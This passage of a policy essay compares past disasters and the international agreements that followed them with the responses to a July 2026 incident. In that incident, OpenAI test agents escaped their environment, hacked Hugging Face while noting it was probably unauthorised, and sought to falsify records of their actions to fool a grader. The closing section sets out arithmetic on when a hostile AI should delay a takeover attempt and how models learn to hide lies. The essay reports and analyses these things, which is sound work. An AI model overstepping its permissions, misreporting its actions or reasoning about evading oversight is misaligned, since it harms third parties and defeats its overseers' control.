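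Clear attribution better distinguishes the shocks that led to agreements from those that did not. The causes of WannaCry and COVID-19 have been disputed, and neither has yet produced a binding agreement in force that deals with its cause. How much governments need to know about the cause depends on the rule they are negotiating. After Chernobyl, they could agree on a duty to warn one another without knowing why the reactor had exploded. Clear attribution is not enough by itself, since the causes of Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Ebola were clear and no treaty followed.

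Cross-border harm separates Chernobyl from the other two reactor accidents, but Ebola and WannaCry also crossed borders and led to no agreement. Nearly all the Ebola deaths were in countries with little influence, so which countries are harmed may matter more than whether the harm crosses borders.

The best predictor of how quickly a shock led to an agreement is whether governments had already drafted or discussed in detail a text that dealt with a fault the shock exposed or a danger it made vivid. A proposed solution alone doesn't predict speed, because almost any problem has one. The hotline, the test ban, the two nuclear conventions and Resolution 1373 all drew on such a text, and they were the only agreements in the table that took less than a year. After WannaCry, governments had voluntary norms but no draft of a binding treaty, and after COVID-19 they had no draft treaty on pandemics.

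"Political alignment" and "aligned incentives" are too vague to test. Few people in early 1986 would have described the United States and the Soviet Union as aligned, yet both signed the notification convention that September. Once it is known whether governments signed an agreement, anyone can find some alignment or conflict between them to explain the outcome. The newsletter's analysis acknowledges that its conditions overlap and are a rough map rather than a predictive model.

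Framing a shock as a global problem has the same weakness as an explanation. Almost every government described COVID-19 as a global emergency but still put its own citizens first. Legitimate authority, as an explanation, fits the actions of the Security Council in 2001 and the central banks in 2008. It fits the Chernobyl conventions less well, because experts from dozens of countries negotiated them by consensus and an objection from one or two nuclear powers nearly stopped them.

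Wilkinson and colleagues use a second list to explain the response to the financial crisis. In it they add symmetric harm, meaning that all the major economies suffered at once. This factor can at least be checked, but the other cases do not support it. The pandemic treaty took more than five years even though COVID-19 hit every major power, while the Security Council acted 17 days after the September 11 attacks, which hit one country.

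It is more useful to ask who would have to pay for the agreement or change their behaviour, and whether it can be adopted without their consent, than to ask whether politics are aligned. An official can usually answer the first two questions before the talks begin.

### Narrow, cheap and already drafted

The agreements reached within a year required little of the governments that made them. The hotline needed only cables and teleprinters. The test ban allowed the weapons laboratories to keep operating, and the notification convention only required a government to send a message. Resolution 1373 seems to be an exception, because it led to new laws in much of the world. But it placed little burden on the Security Council members who voted for it, and many of the people it harmed most, such as jailed protesters and journalists, had no say.

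Basel III is an exception because it cost banks a great deal, but it took more than two years to agree, gave banks until 2019 to comply in full, and did not need ratification. The revised Health Regulations are a partial exception. Reporting an outbreak costs little, but building the laboratories and clinics to detect one is expensive, and most governments missed the deadline for doing so.

The pattern seems different within countries. Romano, in *The Crisis Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, found that American financial laws passed in response to crises had far greater regulatory impact than other financial laws. Large, united majorities in the House of Representatives often passed them under rules that restricted amendments, and many of the bills never had a hearing. A majority in Congress can impose a law on the companies and voters it hurts, but states negotiating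 a treaty usually need the consent of whoever it would hurt, which probably explains why the international agreements were much more modest. Both the domestic laws and the international measures lacked scrutiny. Resolution 1373, for example, required states to make terrorism a crime without defining it.

The best evidence that preparation matters comes from American disasters. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that they produced different kinds of politics. Three Mile Island had less tangible effects and less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, and it came amid a debate that was already polarised.

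Birkland lists six American earthquakes between 1925 and 1994 that each changed policy, but could find only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state law. The difference is surprising because both kinds of disaster destroy buildings. After the San Fernando earthquake killed about 65 people in 1971, California passed laws on hospital safety, instruments for measuring strong shaking, and building near faults.

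Birkland points to the large community of scientists and engineers who wanted a national earthquake programme and kept pressing for one between disasters. When they were not discussing a particular event, witnesses at congressional hearings on earthquakes talked mainly about that programme, while witnesses at hearings on hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief. Congress passed a national earthquake law in 1977 but did not create a similar programme for wind damage until 2004.

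But earthquakes are also more frightening because they strike without warning. Engineers can reduce earthquake damage, while reducing hurricane damage often means telling people where they cannot build, which is unpopular. This comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of having experts ready from the effect of having a remedy that voters will accept.

The American drug law of 1938 is another case in which a text was drafted before the disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) draws on records of Senate hearings that began in December 1933. In the autumn of 1937 a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than a hundred people, and Congress passed the law the following June. Balleisen likewise lists earlier government investment in blocked reforms among the conditions for significant change.

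Governments can also take years to adopt a finished draft. An American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration that warm the climate, was ready years before it became the Kigali Amendment in 2016, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. Governments became willing to adopt it without a disaster to prompt them.

### Agreements without a disaster

If the agreements that follow shocks are narrow, undemanding and well prepared, governments might have reached them anyway. The Outer Space Treaty supports this suspicion. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts in June 1966, the UN General Assembly endorsed an agreed text that December, and the treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967.

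No disaster prompted the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A fire killed three American astronauts on the launch pad little more than an hour after the signing ceremony began, so a researcher who matched treaties to disasters by month might wrongly count the treaty as evidence that disasters produce agreements. It required little sacrifice from either superpower, because missiles on the ground were more useful than bombs in orbit and neither country could yet put a colony on the Moon. Much of the wording came from UN resolutions of 1963, which the better relations after the Cuban missile crisis may have helped to produce. Even so, that is a much weaker influence than a disaster that leads directly to a treaty.

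The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is harder to classify. It required countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, before the end of the century. Scientists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation, but the chemical industry resisted regulation for years. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on the problem but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Governments adopted the Protocol 28 months after that report.

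Accounts differ on whether the discovery of the ozone hole, a warning that seems to have come before anyone was harmed, helped produce the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that it did not influence the talks, because nobody had yet established what caused the hole. Scientists announced strong evidence that CFCs were responsible about two weeks after governments adopted the Protocol. Other participants remembered the discovery as a source of urgency. The political scientist Karen Litfin agreed with them in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that the hole made delegates more willing to act on uncertain science, even though they had decided to leave it out of their discussions.

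Both accounts could be partly right. Negotiators may have set the ozone hole aside in the talks even if pictures of it influenced the ministers they worked for. But progress in 1986 and 1987 also had other causes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, and the Vienna Convention had already given governments a forum and a timetable. The effect of the discovery is easier to see after 1987. In 1990, after scientists had linked the hole to CFCs, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out completely.

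The Protocol also shows that a fairly modest agreement can become an ambitious one if it provides for regular revision. The 1963 partial test ban did not develop this way, and a text for a complete ban took another 33 years.

### What the shock adds

Researchers who study domestic regulation also struggle to work out what would have happened without a disaster. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) presents ten case studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in industrialised democracies. The responses ranged from cosmetic gestures to tighter standards and reorganised institutions.

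*Recalibrating risk* (2017), the concluding chapter of an edited book, explains that the editors chose cases in which regulation typically did follow a crisis, because they wanted to know how regulation changes rather than whether it does. The book therefore cannot show how often a crisis leads to reform. The chapter suggests that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may not have produced significant change. It also notes that Congress created an acid rain programme in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

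Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, tested whether disasters change votes in Congress. The study covered Three Mile Island, the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill. Kahn compared representatives' votes on 15 bills proposed soon after these disasters with their votes on 380 pieces of environmental legislation between 1973 and 2002, according to *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007). On average, representatives were less likely to support the bills tied to the disasters.

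The disasters may not have backfired. Supporters of regulation may ask for more after a disaster, and a stricter bill will lose some votes that a milder one would have won. A disaster can also lead to a vote on a bill that would otherwise never have had one, and a study of votes would miss that effect. Still, Kahn's result counts against the simple idea that a shock converts opponents.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major American financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief act of 2020, and finds no pattern of laws responding to crises. It emphasises unpredictable events and policy entrepreneurs whose proposals changed substantially before becoming law. If that is right, having a draft ready may determine what Congress debates first but not what it passes. However, the sample is small and includes no failed bills, and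 Romano finds clear differences between crisis laws and others.

Matejova argues in *Silver Linings* that scholars focus so much on background conditions that they underrate the effects of disasters themselves. In Matejova's account, some oil spills show that existing institutions have failed and push them in a direction nobody had planned.

One of Matejova's examples is the Torrey Canyon, a tanker that ran aground off south-west England in March 1967 and polluted beaches in Britain and France. The ship was registered in Liberia and had struck a reef in international waters, so it was unclear whether Britain had the right to destroy it and who should pay for the damage. The UN's maritime organisation set up a legal committee to address both questions. In November 1969, governments adopted one convention that let coastal states act against such ships and another that made shipowners liable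 for pollution. Unlike the Chernobyl conventions, the second imposed a real cost on an industry. The two conventions took 32 months to write and agree, longer than the revision of the Health Regulations after SARS or the first version of Basel III.

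## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and what governments did next

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Some of the agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI took days to recognise that the intruders were its own agents. Its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the incident a "warning shot" for OpenAI and for the world.

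In the five months since, governments have introduced bills, held meetings and promised to talk, but have not adopted a binding agreement. Birkland judges how focal an event was by what happens to the agenda over about two years, so any verdict in December 2026 is provisional. But we can already check which of the conditions behind earlier agreements were present.

### Little harm and a slow discovery

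The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Activity peaked on 11 July. These figures are approximate because the researchers had only six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records. OpenAI could remove confidential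 material from the report, but the researchers write that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

The harm was small. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the passwords and keys that open its systems. The company found no sign that the intruder had altered the models and data its users download. OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services. By comparison, the WannaCry attack disrupted 81 English hospital trusts.

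OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed a few days later. Hugging Face then detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose AI was responsible.

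Some agents stayed active inside OpenAI's own network for almost another week. On 19 July, a security alert there prompted an investigation. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI learned from that reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

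OpenAI had taken eleven days from the start of the intrusion, and four days from Hugging Face's public notice, to recognise its role. The United States took seven months to accuse North Korea of the WannaCry attack, but American investigators had to trace a foreign government that was hiding, while OpenAI had the evidence on its own computers.

### A misaligned system or a careless test

Experts disagreed from the first day about what the incident meant. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, denied that the agents had run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He thought the agents had cheated on a test and OpenAI had been slightly reckless to let them get so far.

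There is good evidence for blaming the test. It required the agents to hack, and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some safeguards to measure what they could do. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. OpenAI also had not switched on a monitoring system that it used elsewhere. It later calculated that the current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

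Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that breaking into another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. The agents' records support him. OpenAI found that some agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went ahead, while others refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues report that agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, because they expected a grader to read them. An agent that believed it was following instructions would have had little reason to do that.

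OpenAI's description of the models' behavior changed over the summer. In its July statement, it called them "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. By late August, it said they had taken actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and listed patterns in their training that had probably encouraged this.

The agents were misaligned by the earlier definition, because they acted on aims their makers did not intend. But there is little evidence that they had any aim beyond a passing grade. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, pointed out that whenever the agents issued a potentially destructive cloud command, they asked the system only to simulate it. Poor containment and misalignment can both explain the incident, since better containment would probably have stopped the agents, and it would not have been needed if they had behaved better.

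It still matters which explanation governments stress, because some remedies are harder for companies to adopt than others. Isolating tests and watching them closely is ordinary security work. But if the training methods themselves produce agents that knowingly break rules, companies may have to slow down or change how they build their most profitable products. Soviet officials faced a similar choice after Chernobyl and blamed the operators rather than the reactor's design.

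A third group doubted that the incident mattered. DW noted unsubstantiated claims that it was a publicity stunt. *A big week for AI denialism*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, complained that few people seemed ready to accept what the incident implied. Such doubt resembles the complacency that Tinsley and colleagues found after near misses. Others saw the incident as a turning point, including Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, who called it the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out.

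### Bills in Congress and an older export law

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. It would require the developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to do either after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the main terms:

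- The bill covers systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to train and earned their operator at least 500 million dollars in the previous year.
- Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.
- Fines could reach 2 million dollars a day, or 20 million for defying an emergency order.

The speed is misleading because the bill had already been drafted. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out. Lieu and Moran acted like the policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's theory, and the incident gave them an example for their press release.

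The July intrusion was an awkward example because the bill would probably not have applied to it. The bill defines an incident as something that happens outside structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. The intrusion began inside a test, and the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never meant to release. As after September 11, the proposal that gained most from the shock was the one already prepared, although it addressed a related but different problem.

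The federal government already had some power to stop a model. The bill's sponsors recalled in their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), that the Commerce Department had used an export law to shut down two models made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, because of their hacking abilities. The sponsors called this use of the law awkward, and their bill would add a clearer procedure and a duty to report.

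By mid-September, the Senate had proposals too. Republican John Kennedy had a kill-switch bill, and Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senators expected none of these proposals to move soon, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for passing a law before the November elections as "essentially shut". When Kennedy tried to speed up his bill, the Senate blocked him, as Mark (2026) reported on 20 September in *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*.

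The obstacle was disagreement among lawmakers about which rules to have, rather than a lack of public support. The sponsors of the House bill cited a poll in which 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut systems down, though the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned it, campaigns for stricter rules. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own duties on incident reporting, audits and risk disclosure, while Lieu wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. One of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, moved towards that position in November but has not yet published a new text. As in Fearon's description of international bargaining, each side may prefer either bill to no bill and still hold out for its own.

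The elections changed the bill's chances of passing. Democrats won both chambers, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). On 18 November, House Democrats chose Lieu for a leadership post that begins in January. He wants Congress to pass the bill before then, but it was still in committee at the end of November. President Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, but AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties might cooperate.

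### The White House accord

On 14 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's admission, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later, he and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

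The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments are directly relevant to the July incident, in which one OpenAI team noticed a problem but the people who could have acted on it did not understand it. The accord is not a law, however, and the deadlines have not yet arrived.

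The American government did use one binding power. The Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents, reportedly including some on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The companies must answer, but the Commission was applying an old consumer protection law against unfair and deceptive practices, which it cannot use to write a general safety code for AI.

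OpenAI voluntarily paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The pause may have been a greater immediate burden than any government had imposed by then.

### At the United Nations

The clearest international response came from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), published on 21 September, announced the panel's brief on the incident. The panel found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

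The panel gave weight to both readings of the incident. It called neglect of basic security the "default interpretation and immediate lesson", but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but did not find the uncertainty reassuring. The panel also warned against "apocalyptic" language about AI, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026).

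The panel could respond within two months because the UN General Assembly had created it in August 2025, almost a year before the incident. But it cannot turn its findings into rules, because its mandate is limited to "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports on non-military uses of AI. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency could investigate, draft agreements and call its members together to adopt them, whereas the AI panel can only investigate.

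On 23 September, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that by then, OpenAI had confirmed another incident, from May, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

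The Council can bind every country, as it did 17 days after September 11. But this meeting was a briefing, and any resolution would need the consent of the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

### Washington and Beijing

Two days later, at the end of a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Neither defines an incident or says who must report one or how soon. The 1963 hotline memorandum was also short, but its annex specified the cable's route and the number of teleprinters.

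The channel addresses a gap, because no treaty requires a government to warn others when an AI system escapes its developer's control, just as no general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn Sweden about Chernobyl in 1986. A working channel could also help prevent a dangerous mistake. If American AI agents broke into Chinese systems during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. They would have good reason to want an explanation within hours, but in July OpenAI could not have supplied one for more than a week.

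Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke quotes both in *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

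Britain made its proposal last, on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 cannot make law. Its 2008 pledges on banking mattered because regulators turned them into rules, and AI has no body like the Basel Committee to do the same.

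| Date, 2026 | Response | Reach | Legal force | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | United States | Binding if it passes | In committee |
| 21 September | UN panel's brief | International | None | Published |
| 23 September | Security Council meeting | International | None | Held |
| 25 September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two countries | Voluntary | Announced |
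| 29 September | White House accord | United States | Voluntary | Signed; first deadline 31 December |
| October | Trade Commission's demands for documents | United States | Binding, under older law | Under way |
| November | Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen | Two countries | Voluntary | Announced, with few details |
| 30 November | Manchester Compact | International | Voluntary, as proposed | Britain will seek it in 2027 |

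### How much the incident explains

Four of these responses came within nine days in late September, after two months in which governments had done little except monitor events and introduce bills. The incident alone does not explain that timing. World leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, and Xi's visit to Washington gave both governments a reason to announce something.

Trump's "hoax" remark is the strongest evidence against the simple explanation that the shock changed minds, because he made it eight weeks after OpenAI's admission. Other pressures probably helped bring about the accord two weeks later. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #81*, 2026) describes a surge of public attention afterwards. Prominent people in technology and politics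 called for stricter rules, and an election was approaching. The July incident may have made these warnings more believable, since researchers could now point to something that had happened. The incident and the warnings worked together, and nobody can yet say how much either would have done alone.

Trump's later statements did not show a settled change of mind either. In early November, he said he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

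US–China talks on AI also predated the incident. American and Chinese officials held formal talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' September statements refer to the "next" exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) shows that AI was one subject among many at the summit, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Some kind of AI dialogue would probably have continued without the July incident, whose most likely influence was on the decision to add a channel for incidents.

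A rise in deliberate attacks complicates the later responses. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September in hacking by people who use AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). That month, failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the broadcaster CNN also alarmed Americans, although the administration said they were not linked. Such events make people want action on AI, but they call for different rules, because a kill switch at OpenAI would not stop a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model on rented computers.

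The incident's influence is clearest in the UN panel's brief, which would not exist in that form without it. Its influence is also fairly clear in the attention the kill-switch bill received and in the Security Council's choice of speakers. It was at most one of several causes of the accord and the Manchester Compact.

### The first five months compared with Chernobyl

As of 5 December, 149 days after the intrusion began, no international body has announced that it is drafting an agreement on AI incidents. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's Board ordered the drafting of two treaties on day 25, experts completed the texts on day 111, and governments adopted them on day 153.

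Secrecy does not explain the difference. The Soviet government took two days to admit its accident and four months to publish a detailed account. OpenAI took twelve days to admit its role and 48 days to publish a long report, and it let outsiders read the agents' records. Attribution was unusually good compared with WannaCry, where it was slow and disputed, and COVID-19, where it is still missing. It was also fragile, because it depended on two companies choosing to publish what they knew. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has since called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but remains ambivalent about government shutdown powers, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

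The July incident did almost no harm to other countries, unlike Chernobyl, which harmed enough of them to give dozens of governments a grievance. It mainly affected Hugging Face, which, like OpenAI, has its headquarters in the United States. A foreign minister could reasonably regard it as an American matter.

Governments also lacked a ready international text like the IAEA's guidelines before Chernobyl. They can borrow from existing material, including the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. But they had not agreed on an international version before July, so they had no voluntary guidelines to make binding. The burden of a duty to warn is less of an excuse, because it would be as light for AI as it was for nuclear power if governments kept the duty separate from the harder question of limiting what companies may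 build.

Three Mile Island is a closer match for the July incident than Chernobyl. The 1979 accident also did no measurable harm abroad and led to no treaty, but it frightened the American nuclear industry into inspecting itself. The White House accord, with its safety teams and outside auditors, resembles INPO, the institute that nuclear operators founded that year. But a government regulator backed INPO, and the accord's auditors will have no such backing unless Congress creates a regulator for AI.

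## Whether AI would cause a survivable disaster early enough to act on

A later AI failure could do much more harm than the July incident, and some people hope such a failure will frighten governments into acting while they still can. For that to work, a damaging event has to come before an unstoppable one, people who can act have to recognise it as a warning, and they need enough time left to act. If each of these has a 70% chance, given that the ones before it have happened, all three will happen only about a third of the time. Someone can therefore be fairly optimistic about every step and still not expect the warning to work.

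### Why a visible failure might come first

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the basic case for expecting early warnings in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Weaker AI systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when people will catch them. If current training methods produce systems that lie, break out of test environments or take resources without permission, researchers should see this first in systems too weak to get away with it. They can also test for it by giving a system the chance to misbehave somewhere safe. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing.

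The number of systems in use also makes a noticeable failure more likely. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance per task of failing in a way that people notice, the chance of getting through ten million tasks without such a failure is about 0.005%. But this assumes that failures are independent, and copies of one model share the same training, so if one would hold back, the others probably would too. Models from a few competing developers with different methods may vary more than a million copies of one model.

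Overconfidence could also make failures happen earlier. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, if many AI systems were in a position to try to seize power, the first to try would probably be one that overrated its chances, and it would probably fail.

All of this depends on capability growing in fairly small steps, so that for some time AI systems can do damage but people can still stop them. The July incident is modest evidence that such a period exists, since the agents broke into a real company and people stopped them. But there is little sign that those agents were trying to do more than get a passing grade, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems with larger goals.

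### Why a capable system might wait

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost have to come from a much weaker AI. They also deny that harm must grow in proportion to ability, and say that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

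A little arithmetic shows when waiting would make sense for a system with hostile aims. Let its chance of success be p₁ if it acts now and p₂ if it waits, and let s be the chance that it will still be running, with the same aims, when the better opportunity comes. Waiting is the better choice when

s × p₂ > p₁

If acting now has a 5% chance of success and acting later a 90% chance, the system should wait as long as s is above about 5.6%. That threshold is low, but a system that expected its developer to retrain or replace it within weeks might still fall below it, and would then have reason to act at once despite the poor odds. Frequent retraining therefore makes an early, failed attempt more likely, unless the system expects its successors to share its aims and can leave the attempt to them.

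The strategic-waiting argument depends on a system whose aims extend beyond its current task and survive further training, and which can judge its own chances and its overseers' abilities fairly accurately. None of this is certain, and a single impatient or overconfident system would be enough to give people a warning. Carlsmith suspects, however, that the necessary skills may arrive together, because seeing the benefits of power takes much the same understanding as seeing the consequences of getting caught. In that case, the period of clumsy attempts could be very short or never happen.

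Carlsmith adds that warnings may become rarer as AI systems improve, even if nobody has fixed their aims. Developers who penalise a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. The safety record would look better each year, and people might conclude that the early failures happened because the models were not intelligent enough.

Developers' precautions also weaken the auction argument. Good monitoring stops the weakest attempts, often before outsiders hear of them, so the first one that gets past it will probably come from a more capable system. A long quiet period is therefore poor evidence of safety, though this is no reason to monitor less.

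The best reply to the strategic-waiting argument may be that a late attempt could fail too. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report expected a power-seeking system to emerge among many other advanced systems, which would help people keep it in check. If so, even a capable system might never become confident of winning. This reply depends on the other systems not sharing the same flaw, which is doubtful if most developers train their models in similar ways.

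A criminal or a government could cause an early AI disaster by using a fairly weak system to attack a power grid or help make a pathogen. But such a disaster would be evidence about misuse more than about loss of control. A severe pandemic could even reduce the time left to prepare for loss of control, because governments would spend a year or more fighting it while AI companies carried on working.

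### Whether people would recognise the danger

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the classic argument that no sign will be clear enough. The essay is about the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and it applies to disasters only indirectly. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

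Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate to act on signs of danger because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but everybody in the building knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He argues that signs of approaching AGI will always be more like smoke under a door, because someone can explain them away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could reasonably say that chess was easier than they had thought.

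The people closest to a technology can misjudge its prospects too. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that progress depends on what the leading project knows, so outsiders will usually be even further behind than Fermi was.

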